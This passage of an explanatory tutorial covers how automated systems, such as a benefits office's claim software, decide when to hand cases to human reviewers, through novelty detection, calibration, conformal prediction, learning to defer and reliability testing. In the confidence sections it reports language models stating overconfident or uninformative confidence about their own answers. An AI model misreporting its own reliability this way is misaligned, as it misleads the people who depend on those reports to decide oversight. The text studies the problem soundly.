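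A distance detector can catch claims under the new disability scheme if they produce unusual features. But a model learns only the features that help with its task. Li and colleagues trained an image model to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537.

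*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) uses distance more strictly. For each answer, the program stores the queries to which an expert gave that answer. It decides a new query alone only if the query falls inside the region spanned by the stored queries for one answer, and otherwise calls the expert. The program never errs if the expert is always right and the queries for each answer form a region without dents or holes. It needs very many expert answers when each query has hundreds of features, so the researchers also built a version that guesses more often but can make mistakes even when those conditions hold.

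Density can fail badly as a measure of familiarity, although it looks like the most direct one. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to images like those they were trained on. The models seemed to have captured low-level statistics of the images more than what the images showed. A better density model doesn't necessarily help. When Li and colleagues made one model fit the familiar data worse, it became better at detecting unfamiliar data.

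Energy reflects the overall level of the logits, which an ordinary confidence score discards. Logits of 2 for "grant" and 0 for "refuse" give a confidence of 88%, and so do logits of 10 and 8, because only the gap affects confidence. The energies are about −2.1 and −10.1, so the first claim looks more unusual because its energy is higher. However, *CORE* points out that any method based only on logits will miss an unfamiliar input that produces high logits.

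### The model's own confidence

A classifier's confidence is usually its highest softmax probability, which comes from the logits:

confidence = largest value, over answers k, of exp(f_k) / [sum over answers j of exp(f_j)]

Confidence is useful for hard but familiar cases such as the plasterer's, where conflicting documents should bring the two logits close together and lower the confidence. It is much worse for detecting unfamiliar cases because it measures how much better one known answer fits than the other, even if neither fits. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. At those thresholds, scores based on logits also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

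A model can even be most confident on inputs unlike any it has seen. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a common type of neural network. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a straight-line function of the input. If you multiply an input x by a larger and larger number α, you eventually enter a region that continues for ever. From there on,

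f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed numbers for that region. The gap between the highest logit and the others keeps growing with α, so for almost every starting input the confidence approaches 100%.

Suppose the benefits software's logit for "grant" exceeds its logit for "refuse" by 3 for every 1,000 of monthly rent. At a rent of 500, the gap is 1.5 and the confidence is 82%. If the scanner misreads 500 as 5,000, the gap becomes 15 and the confidence rises above 99.99%. A simple rule that escalates implausible rents would catch this error, but a confidence threshold would not.

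The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues also proved that another type of network, whose output depends on the distance to stored training examples, assigns nearly equal confidence to each answer when the input is far from those examples. Overconfidence on strange inputs is therefore a property of particular designs, including very common ones.

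### Confidence stated in words

Customers of a language model often can't see its logits, but they can prompt it to state its confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. When the task was to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their stated chance of being right averaged 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%.

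Across all versions of the age-at-death test, the average confidence of models that reason before answering was within a percentage point of their average score, while the other models' average confidence was about 14 points too high. These models are all old now, but newer ones don't always do better.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average of (p − y)². Here p is the stated probability of being right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a wrong answer given with 98% confidence costs 0.96. Guessing among four options and admitting to a 25% chance scores about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,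 was one of the newest.

Strong models can still be very overconfident on difficult work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose unsolved mathematical problems that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 problems that turned out to be valid, its average estimated chance of success was 62%, but it solved nine (10%). Letting the model choose probably widened the gap, since problems whose difficulty it underestimated were more likely to be chosen.

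Even so, the scores helped to rank the problems. The model solved four of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70. A good ranking is enough to decide which cases to review first, even when the probabilities are badly calibrated.

Ranking cases by confidence is sometimes too unreliable to use. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), five models stated average confidence between 0.83 and 0.95, with little difference between right and wrong decisions. A tuned rule based on confidence alone changed none of the models' actions. The range of scores also varies between models. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), on labelling qualitative research data, found that GPT-4o never stated a confidence above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would send everything to a person. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, a threshold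 that used to work may escalate every claim or none.

Changing how the question is asked can help a little. Sanz-Guerrero (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, improved calibration by up to 26% by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it. A separate program trained to predict errors may help more. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes one that gave some answers less than a 1% chance of being right when the model's stated confidence was 100%. All of those answers were wrong. But reviewers guided by the program would still have had to check 79% of responses to bring overall accuracy to 95%.

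### Disagreement among models or repeated answers

The office could also train several models on different samples of past claims and escalate when they disagree. A standard measure subtracts the models' average uncertainty from the uncertainty of their combined prediction:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two answers. If one model gives 99% probability to "grant" and another gives 99% to "refuse", their average is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, and subtracting this from 1 gives a disagreement of 0.92 bits. If both models are split evenly, the disagreement is zero. The formula can therefore distinguish a claim on which the models disagree from one on which each model is uncertain.

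With a language model, it is easier to ask the same question several times. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −[sum over groups g of p(g) log p(g)]

Here p(g) is the share of answers in group g. Ten differently worded refusals count as one group and give an entropy of zero. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) reports that this entropy measure usually gives better-calibrated scores than asking the model how confident it is, although longer reasoning improves the stated scores. The drawback, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes, is that the system has to generate several answers before it can decide whether to escalate.

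Disagreement between models can reveal unstable answers, but it misses mistakes they all share. If every model learned from payslips in the same few layouts, all of them may misread the porter's payslip in the same way. More training data can make this worse. Li and colleagues showed that models that fit familiar data become more alike as that data accumulates, so their disagreement becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

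### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. The office could use the 600 salaried claims that its experienced caseworkers decided for the local tests, provided that the supplier hasn't trained the model on them. The steps are:

1. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 2%.
2. For each of the n decided claims, calculate 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A high value means the model did badly.
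3. Sort these values from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 600 claims, this is the 589th. Call it q.
4. For a new claim, include every answer for which 1 − p is no greater than q.

Suppose q is 0.8, so an answer goes into the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 20%. A claim with 90% for "grant" and 10% for "refuse" gets the set {grant}, and the software decides it. A claim with 70% for "grant" and 30% for "refuse" gets {grant, refuse}, and a caseworker decides it. With a lower q, a set can also be empty, which is another reason to escalate.

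The guarantee is

P(correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

and it holds whatever the model's quality, as long as the new claims and the 600 old ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of cases. A poor model simply produces more sets with two answers.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Of 900 salaried claims, about 18 would get a set without the correct answer. If 150 claims get both answers, their sets must include the correct one, so all 18 errors are among the 750 claims that the software decides. This raises its error rate on those claims from 2% to 2.4%. The guarantee is also an average, so the software could do much worse on claims with phone photos and make up for it on typed forms. The office most needs the guarantee when the local factory closes and its former workers apply, but the guarantee lapses then because the new claims no longer match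 the old ones.

Conformal prediction sets a cut-off and doesn't improve the underlying signal. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, adding it did not change the ranking of cases, though the test had only 26. The prediction sets it produces may also help the person who receives the case. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which people made more accurate decisions with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size.

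### Why no detector recognises every novelty

Training data shows a detector what familiar cases look like. How suspicious a new input x is also depends on what the unfamiliar cases look like, and nobody has that information. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

Suppose familiar claims come from people with incomes around 2,000 a month. A detector that flags high incomes works best if the next new scheme is for people with high incomes, but it misses claims under a scheme for people with no income. Flagging both extremes produces more false alarms and still misses a scheme for people who earn 2,000.

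*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems about learning to detect unfamiliar inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. These results rule out a general guarantee that detection can be learned, but detectors can still be useful, and Fang notes that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

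A detector can do well if its builders know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "anything else" class, but not hamsters and mice, which resembled the familiar classes more. The benefits office could add housing claims to its "anything else" class and expect to catch more of them. It would have less reason to expect to catch claims for a disability scheme that doesn't exist yet.

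Published detector scores are hard to use because results on one dataset may not hold on another. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) found that gains from tuning a detector on known sets of unfamiliar images disappeared on a set the detector had never seen. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that Mahalanobis distance had the best average result across 17 image domains but failed badly on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. A supplier that quotes a detection rate should say which kinds of unfamiliar input it tested and whether it had tuned the detector on them.

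### The Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, encountered heavy smoke at a fire scene in Las Vegas (The Next Web, *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*). Zoox described the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The smoke hid the scene, and nobody had yet put cones around it. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it as it reversed out, and first responders then placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries.

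Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The software already had some ability to do this, which an update released on 15 July improved. According to an earlier version of the filing with NHTSA, the interim step was to strengthen the measures that kept cars away from active fires. This worked like an exclusion rule, and presumably protected only against fires that Zoox knew about.

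In Thailand, the software rejected too many images and patients made needless journeys. The Zoox car had the opposite problem and kept going when it should have stopped. By the time it braked, it was already where firefighters were working, so the warning came too late to keep it out of their way. Zoox found no other event of this kind, and one event is too few to estimate how often the software would have missed smoke. But emergency scenes were a foreseeable hazard. The week before Zoox announced the recall, the top US car safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Developers can stage such scenes on a test track, with and without cones, and measure how far away the car recognises them.

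### Most flags will be false when anomalies are rare

Suppose 10 of the benefits office's 1,000 daily applications are anomalous. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

real flags = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false flags = 0.05 × 990 = 49.5

The office gets about 59 flags a day, of which 9 (15%) are for anomalous applications. The detector still misses one anomalous application. At 12 minutes a review, caseworkers spend about ten hours a day on ordinary applications that the detector flagged.

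Catching all ten anomalous applications would add one real flag, but the number of false flags would not change. Reducing the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% would cut the total to about 19 flags, nearly half of them real. Moving the threshold usually improves either the detection rate or the false-flag rate and worsens the other, so the office has to weigh missed anomalies against extra reviews.

Adding more detectors doesn't avoid the problem. If five detectors each wrongly flag 5% of ordinary applications, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag 23%, or about 224 a day. That is almost twice the 120 reviews that the office's three caseworkers can do. Before adding a detector, the office should test it on past claims to see how many errors it finds that the existing detectors miss.

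If the factory closes and 100 of the 1,000 applications become anomalous, the same detector raises 135 flags, and the share that are real rises to two-thirds. The caseworkers can't review every flag, but the office can see on the first day that its applicants have changed, because the number of flags has jumped from 59 to 135.

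## Setting the threshold for sending a case to a person

The benefits office can now score each claim by how likely the software is to be wrong, but it still has to choose the score at which a caseworker takes over. To find the threshold with the lowest total cost, the office has to assign a cost to each review and each error.

### Comparing two costs

Suppose a wrong decision costs 400 on average, counting the work of putting it right and the harm to the applicant. A 12-minute review costs 20, and caseworkers get 10% of the claims they review wrong. Let p be the probability that the software is wrong about a particular claim, L the cost of an error, k the cost of a review, and e the probability that the reviewer is wrong. The expected costs are:

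cost if the software decides = pL

cost if a reviewer decides = k + eL

Escalation is cheaper when pL is greater than k + eL. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

escalate when p > k/L + e

With the office's figures, the cut-off is 20/400 + 0.10 = 0.15, or 15%. If the software has a 25% chance of being wrong about a claim, its decision costs 100 on average and a review costs 60, so the claim should go to a caseworker. If the chance is 10%, the software's decision costs 40 on average, which is less than the review, so the software should decide the claim.

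If an office did not account for caseworkers' mistakes, it would set the cut-off at 5%. It would then pay caseworkers to review claims that the AI system had a 7% chance of getting wrong, even though the caseworkers would get 10% of them wrong.

### Chow's rule

An older version of this rule comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), about pattern-recognition systems that can decline to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) explains that Chow gave each refusal a fixed penalty. The system should decline when its expected loss from answering is higher than that penalty. In this model nobody decides the declined cases, so the rule doesn't account for a reviewer's mistakes. For the benefits office, this is equivalent to a reviewer who never errs, so e is zero and the rule becomes p > k/L.

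When there are two possible answers, the rule creates a middle band where the system declines. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which declining is treated as a fifth as bad as an error. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and declines in between. Probabilities of 88% and 96% both lead to a "yes", so the office needs its probabilities to be most accurate near the cut-offs.

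Some organisations will struggle to measure a caseworker's time and a lost home on the same scale. They can instead set a maximum error rate for the cases the system decides, or a minimum coverage, which is the share of cases it decides. Franc and colleagues proved that under either limit, the best system ranks cases by expected loss and declines those above a threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) also avoids assigning values to errors, by limiting how many cases the system may decline. With three caseworkers, the benefits office could set coverage at 88% and review the 120 claims that the software is most likely to get wrong.

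### A day's costs at the benefits office

Suppose the 15% cut-off sends 200 of the day's 1,000 claims to caseworkers: all 100 from self-employed applicants and 100 of the 900 from salaried ones. For simplicity, this example treats grants and refusals alike.

1. The software decides the other 800 claims and gets 776 right. Its 24 errors cost 24 × 400 = 9,600.
2. The 200 reviews cost 200 × 20 = 4,000.
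3. Caseworkers get 180 of the 200 right. Their 20 errors cost 20 × 400 = 8,000.
4. The total is 9,600 + 4,000 + 8,000 = 21,600.

With no review, the software's 80 errors would cost 32,000. If caseworkers reviewed everything, the reviews alone would cost 20,000. Assuming they got 98% of the 800 easier claims right, they would make 16 errors on those and 20 on the harder ones, and these errors would add another 14,400.

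| | No review | Review of 200 claims | Review of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviews | 0 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 80 | 44 | 36 |
| Cost of wrong decisions | 32,000 | 17,600 | 14,400 |
| Total | 32,000 | 21,600 | 34,400 |
| Joint reliability | 92.0% | 95.6% | 96.4% |

Reviewing every case is the most accurate option and the most expensive. The extra 800 reviews prevent only eight more errors, at a cost of 2,000 per error prevented. That would be worth paying if a wrong decision cost more than 2,000, as it might if someone loses their home.

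Reviewing 200 claims a day takes five caseworkers, and the office has three. Since the cost of 20 per review already includes the caseworker's time, the office would save money by hiring two more. Until they start, it has to raise the cut-off so that only 120 claims a day exceed it.

### Learning where people do better

The 15% cut-off assumes that caseworkers are equally likely to err on every claim, but in the example they get 10% of the harder claims wrong and only 2% of the easier ones. Some claims that are hard for the software are easy for a caseworker who can phone the employer. Learning to defer is a way of training the system to account for these differences, using records of people's past decisions.

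*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a rule based on its uncertainty would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide.

The same thing can happen at the benefits office:

| Claim | Software wrong | Caseworker wrong | Cost if software decides | Cost if caseworker decides |
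|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear payslip from an employer who answers the phone | 12% | 1% | 48 | 24 |
| Tax return with foreign income | 30% | 40% | 120 | 180 |

A fixed 15% cut-off leaves the payslip to the software and sends the tax return to the caseworker, for a total expected cost of 228. Choosing the option with the lower expected cost for each claim reverses both decisions and reduces the total to 144.

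Learning to defer aims to minimise the average loss of the whole system. This is the model's loss on the cases it decides, plus the reviewer's loss on the cases it passes on. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write this as follows, with slightly simplified notation:

system loss = E[model loss × 1{r(x) = 0} + reviewer loss × 1{r(x) = 1}]

x is the case, and r(x) is the routing decision, which is 0 if the model decides and 1 if the reviewer does. 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, so only one of the two losses counts in each case. For the office, the model loss is 400 if the software is wrong and 0 if it is right. The reviewer loss is 20 for the review, plus 400 if the caseworker is wrong. The routing that minimises this average follows the rule p > k/L + e, but e now varies from claim to claim. Madras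 and colleagues proved that if the reviewer's loss is the same for every case, learning to defer is equivalent to learning when to decline.

This loss is hard to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag use a substitute. They add "defer" to the model's possible answers and train it to minimise

−log P(right answer) − 1{reviewer was right} × log P(defer)

where P is the probability the model gives to each option. The first term gets smaller as the model gives the right answer more probability. The second gets smaller as it gives "defer" more probability, but it counts only for past cases that the reviewer got right. In theory, with unlimited data and no restriction on what the model can learn, this produces the best possible division of cases when reviews are free.

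A simpler method is to train the model by itself, train a second program to predict the reviewer's mistakes, and give each case to the model or the reviewer, whichever is more likely to be right. But training the model this way uses part of its limited data and capacity on cases that will go to the reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag compared the methods on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated reviewer who always recognised five kinds and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training got 70.1% of cases right and the simpler method got 62.3%.

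Another test used real people's answers to simulate an average reviewer. Joint training was again more accurate, at 96.3% against 95.1%, but the model decided only 52% of the images, compared with 79%. At the benefits office's prices, the extra accuracy would save 4.8 per case and the extra reviews would cost 5.6, so the less accurate system would be slightly cheaper. That version of joint training treated reviews as free. An office that wants to limit reviews has to include their cost in the loss.

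Learning to defer can benefit from a reviewer who is less accurate than the model. Madras and colleagues tested this on US data about whether defendants would reoffend. They made their simulated reviewer unreliable by reversing 30% of its predictions about younger people. The best combination was more accurate than the model or the reviewer alone, and it sent the reviewer fewer cases about younger people than a system trained only to decline cases. Real reviewers' mistakes may be much harder to predict than these artificial ones.

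### Several reviewers and a limited budget

With several reviewers, the office can calculate k + eL for each and choose the reviewer with the lowest expected cost, unless the software's is lower. Suppose a tax specialist costs 50 per review and gets 5% of claims with foreign income wrong. The expected cost of sending such a claim to the specialist is 50 + 0.05 × 400 = 70, compared with 120 for the software and 180 for an ordinary caseworker. The payslip should still go to the caseworker, because the specialist's fee alone is more than the caseworker's expected cost of 24.

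Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) developed substitute losses for training systems to choose among several experts, who may be people or other models. Under certain conditions, if the kind of model being trained can divide the cases without any loss, minimising their substitute loss will find such a division. Earlier losses for several experts lacked this guarantee.

Training is expensive if every expert has to answer every training case. Four experts and 5,000 cases require 20,000 answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that asks at most one expert about each case, choosing the questions that are most useful for deciding between possible routing rules. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the expert answers, and the saving was larger with more experts.

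The office might also pay for more information, such as an employer's payroll record. A caseworker who can't interpret a payslip may need the record, while a specialist may manage without it. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose the expert and the information together, minimising errors plus the fees for both. They tested it on two datasets, one that involved retrieving documents and one that involved buying sensitive data. When all the extra information was available for training, their method had the lowest average loss at every fee they tried. When they had to pay for the training information, buying some of it for each case usually worked better than buying all of it for fewer cases.

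Reviewers can also run short of time during the day. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) count the delay that escalating a case causes for later ones against escalating it, so the system escalates less as the queue grows.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule depends on an accurate p. Suppose the software estimates a 10% chance of error on claims with phone photos, but it gets 25% of them wrong. It keeps these claims at an expected cost of 100 each, when a review would cost 60. With 50 such claims a day, the office loses 2,000 a day, even though its formula is correct.

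Saketos and colleagues measured the effect of trusting a bad confidence score. They had two small language models answer each question 20 times and used how often the answers agreed as the score. On medical exam questions, when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A rule that treated the score as the true probability of being right led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best method that learned from reviewers' answers. On two sets of maths problems, where agreement was a better guide to accuracy, the rule was generally competitive with the learning methods.

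The office can partly fix this by grouping past claims by score and using each group's error rate as p. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors. They propose a separate threshold for each type of answer, which did better on remote-sensing images. The benefits office could use one threshold for proposed grants and another for proposed refusals.

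### When errors have different costs

Separate thresholds also make sense if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong grant. Suppose the harm is 800 for a wrong refusal and 200 for a wrong grant, and caseworkers make each mistake 10% of the time. Let q be the probability that the applicant qualifies.

cost of an automatic refusal = 800q

cost of an automatic grant = 200(1 − q)

cost of a review = 20 + 0.10 × [800q + 200(1 − q)] = 40 + 60q

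Comparing these costs gives the cheapest choice for each claim:

| Who decides | When every error costs 400 | When a wrong refusal costs 800 and a wrong grant 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses | q below 15% | q below 5.4% |
| Caseworker decides | q from 15% to 85% | q from 5.4% to 61.5% |
| Software grants | q above 85% | q above 61.5% |

Even these figures are averages. A wrong refusal may inconvenience someone with savings for a few weeks, while someone else may lose their home. If a wrong refusal would cost 4,000, the software should refuse on its own only when the applicant has less than about a 1% chance of qualifying. The office rarely knows in advance who would lose their home, which supports its plan to have a caseworker review every refusal.

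Reviews can also cost applicants money. If a caseworker takes a week to reach a claim that the software would have granted overnight, the applicant goes without payment for that week. The office should count this delay in k, or it will escalate too many claims that would probably be granted.

### When one group gets most of the reviews

The 15% cut-off sends all self-employed applicants to a caseworker but only 11% of salaried applicants. Self-employed people get more accurate decisions than the software would give them, but they wait longer. Giving both groups the same review rate of 20% would leave 80 self-employed claims a day to software that gets about a third of such claims wrong. It would be better to review self-employed claims faster or improve the software's accuracy on them. The office should measure waiting times and final error rates separately for each group, because a high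 review rate does not by itself show that a group is worse off.

Rare types of case can have the same problem. In *Too Much of the Same* (2026), Pesenti, Teso and colleagues tested three deferral methods on the task of finding collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods sent about 10% of all X-rays to a person, they sent 38% to 48% of those that showed a collapsed lung.

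Routing can also make unfairness worse. Mozannar and Sontag tested a system that labels tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. The model wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 22.6 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. They added a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate for both groups and for whom this gap was only 3 points. When the system gave each tweet to whichever of the two seemed more likely to be right, the gap grew to 44.9 points. Testing the model and the reviewer separately would not have revealed the increase.

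### When there are too few human decisions

To estimate e, the office needs claims with both a caseworker's decision and an independently established right answer. Old case files usually contain only the decision. Suppose an expert panel checks caseworkers' decisions on 30 claims with foreign income and finds three mistakes. The estimated error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%, so the cut-off for these claims could be anywhere from 7% to 32%. Until the office has more evidence, it should estimate e for a few broad groups of claims instead of training a router to find fine distinctions.

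To get more out of small samples, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, train a program on a few decisions by each expert, then use it to predict which other cases that expert would get right. These predictions fill in the missing training data. In tests with as few as 20 examples per expert, the results quickly approached those from complete records as more examples were added. But the experts were simulated, and each was always right about certain kinds of image and always wrong about the rest. A caseworker who makes more mistakes late in the afternoon would be harder to predict from 20 examples.

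The office may also stop collecting the evidence it needs. In the setting Saketos and colleagues studied, the system receives the right answer only when a person reviews a case. If the system happens to be right in the first few reviews of one type of claim, it may start keeping all such claims and never get the evidence that it is often wrong about them. Their method avoids this by assuming low accuracy until there are enough reviews to justify a higher estimate. The office's daily audit of 20 random decisions also helps, because it includes claims that the software kept.

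Changing the threshold can also change how well reviewers do. Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people classify 150 galaxy images, passed on by a deferral method, as smooth or not smooth. People classified 62% of the smooth images correctly when 90% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when only 10% were, though overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups. Long runs of the same answer may have made people doubt their judgement. Trained caseworkers may not react in the same way, since the participants had no special expertise and got no feedback. Still, if a new threshold fills the queue with claims that should nearly all be granted, the office should measure e again on that mix of claims.

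## Testing the system and its reviewers together

An applicant gets one decision, whether the software or a caseworker made it, so before launch the benefits office needs to know how often the two together decide claims correctly and how sure it can be of that figure.

### Joint reliability

Joint reliability, R, combines three quantities:

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

Here c is coverage, a is the system's accuracy on the cases it decides alone, and h is the reviewers' accuracy on the cases it escalates. With the 15% cut-off, the software keeps 80% of claims and gets 97% of them right, while caseworkers get 90% of the others right:

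R = 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.956, or 95.6%

Suppose the office has promised 95% joint reliability. The software contributes 0.776, so caseworkers must contribute at least 0.174 by getting 87% of escalated claims right. If they get only 85% right, joint reliability drops to 94.6% and the office breaks its promise, even though the software hasn't changed. The software's accuracy can fall even less, from 97% to 96.25%, because it decides four times as many claims.

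The office has to measure h on escalated claims. Caseworkers would get 96.4% of all 1,000 claims right, but most of those claims are easy. Using that figure for h would give a joint reliability of 96.9%, which is too high because caseworkers mostly see the hard claims. Both accuracies also depend on the threshold. If the office escalates only the 120 riskiest claims, caseworkers get a harder mix and the software decides an additional 80 doubtful claims, so a and h may both fall.

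R also gives equal weight to wrong refusals and wrong grants. An office that cares more about wrong refusals needs to set and test a separate limit for them.

### Choosing a rule on some cases and testing it on others

Suppose the office tries 50 thresholds on 500 old claims and picks the cheapest one that reaches 95%. Some thresholds will have reached 95% partly by luck, and picking the cheapest favours those, so the chosen threshold will probably do worse on new claims.

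Researchers at the AI company Scale AI published a procedure for avoiding this in September 2026. They call it READY, for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and describe it in *READY or Not*. The benefits office would apply it like this:

1. Define a correct decision and set a target, such as 95%.
2. Split the test claims at random into a development set and a qualification set.
3. On the development set, find the cheapest escalation rule that beats the target by a chosen margin.
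4. Freeze the rule, including its threshold.
5. Apply it to the qualification set and calculate the joint reliability.
6. Calculate a lower confidence bound for that figure, and approve the rule only if the bound reaches the target.

If the rule fails and the office adjusts the threshold, it needs new claims for the next test. At 95% confidence, a rule that falls just short of the target has about a one in 20 chance of passing, so an office that keeps retrying will eventually approve a bad rule.

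If escalation happens only after the software has finished with a claim, the office can compare thresholds by running the software once on each claim. It can save every answer with its confidence score and work out which claims each threshold would have escalated. This doesn't work if caseworkers step in partway through, for example to ask an applicant for a missing payslip, because their action changes what the software does next. The office then has to try each escalation rule in practice or simulate it.

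### How many cases the test needs

A sample can make the system look better than it is. The lower confidence bound allows for this, and a simple approximation is

lower bound = R − 1.645 × √[R(1 − R)/n]

where n is the number of cases. The value 1.645 gives 95% confidence, meaning that if the office repeated the test many times, about 95% of the bounds would lie below the true reliability. Suppose the software and caseworkers together get 478 of 500 claims right:

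0.956 − 1.645 × √(0.956 × 0.044/500) = 0.941

The test therefore supports a claim of about 94.1% but not one of 95%. An exact calculation is a little stricter and gives 93.8%.

Rearranging the formula shows how many claims the office would need for a measured 95.6% to support a target of 95%:

n = 1.645² × 0.956 × 0.044/(0.956 − 0.95)² ≈ 3,200

The exact method needs a few hundred more claims. At 12 minutes each, establishing the right answers for 3,200 claims would take one expert 80 working days. The test needs so many claims because the measured figure is only 0.6 percentage points above the target, and halving that gap would roughly quadruple the number needed. If the office measured 97% instead, a few hundred would be enough. It may take less work to escalate more claims, or promise less, than to run the larger test.

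Even with 3,200 claims, the office would have only about a 50% chance of passing. If the true reliability is 95.6%, around half of all samples will fall below that, and their bounds will miss the target. The office would need more than 7,000 claims for an 80% chance of passing.

These calculations assume the claims are independent. If 200 of them come from one employer whose payslips the software misreads, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 200. *READY or Not* recommends keeping such groups together in the statistics and counting repeated runs on the same case as one case.

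The test also provides much less evidence about the caseworkers than about the software, because the caseworkers would decide only about 100 of the 500 claims. If they got 90 of those right, the exact lower bound on their accuracy would be about 84%, which is below the 87% they need. The office can estimate h more precisely by adding escalated claims to the test, as long as it still weights escalated claims at 20% when calculating R.

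### Risk–coverage curves

To compare thresholds, the office can draw a risk–coverage curve. The office sorts the claims by the system's confidence, from highest to lowest. At each point in the list, it plots the share of claims so far (coverage) and the error rate among them (selective risk).

The curve for the office's software shows an error rate of 3% at 80% coverage and 8% when the software decides every claim. It rises because increasing coverage adds claims with lower confidence scores, which the software gets wrong more often. If the confidence score were useless, the curve would be roughly flat at 8%, since escalating claims at random doesn't change the error rate on the rest.

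The area under the curve (AURC) summarises it in one number:

AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc

where r(c) is the selective risk at coverage c. This is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. A system can have a low AURC because it rarely errs or because its confidence score picks out the errors well. The AUROC measures only the ranking, which here means how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones.

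### Sixteen systems on clinical audits

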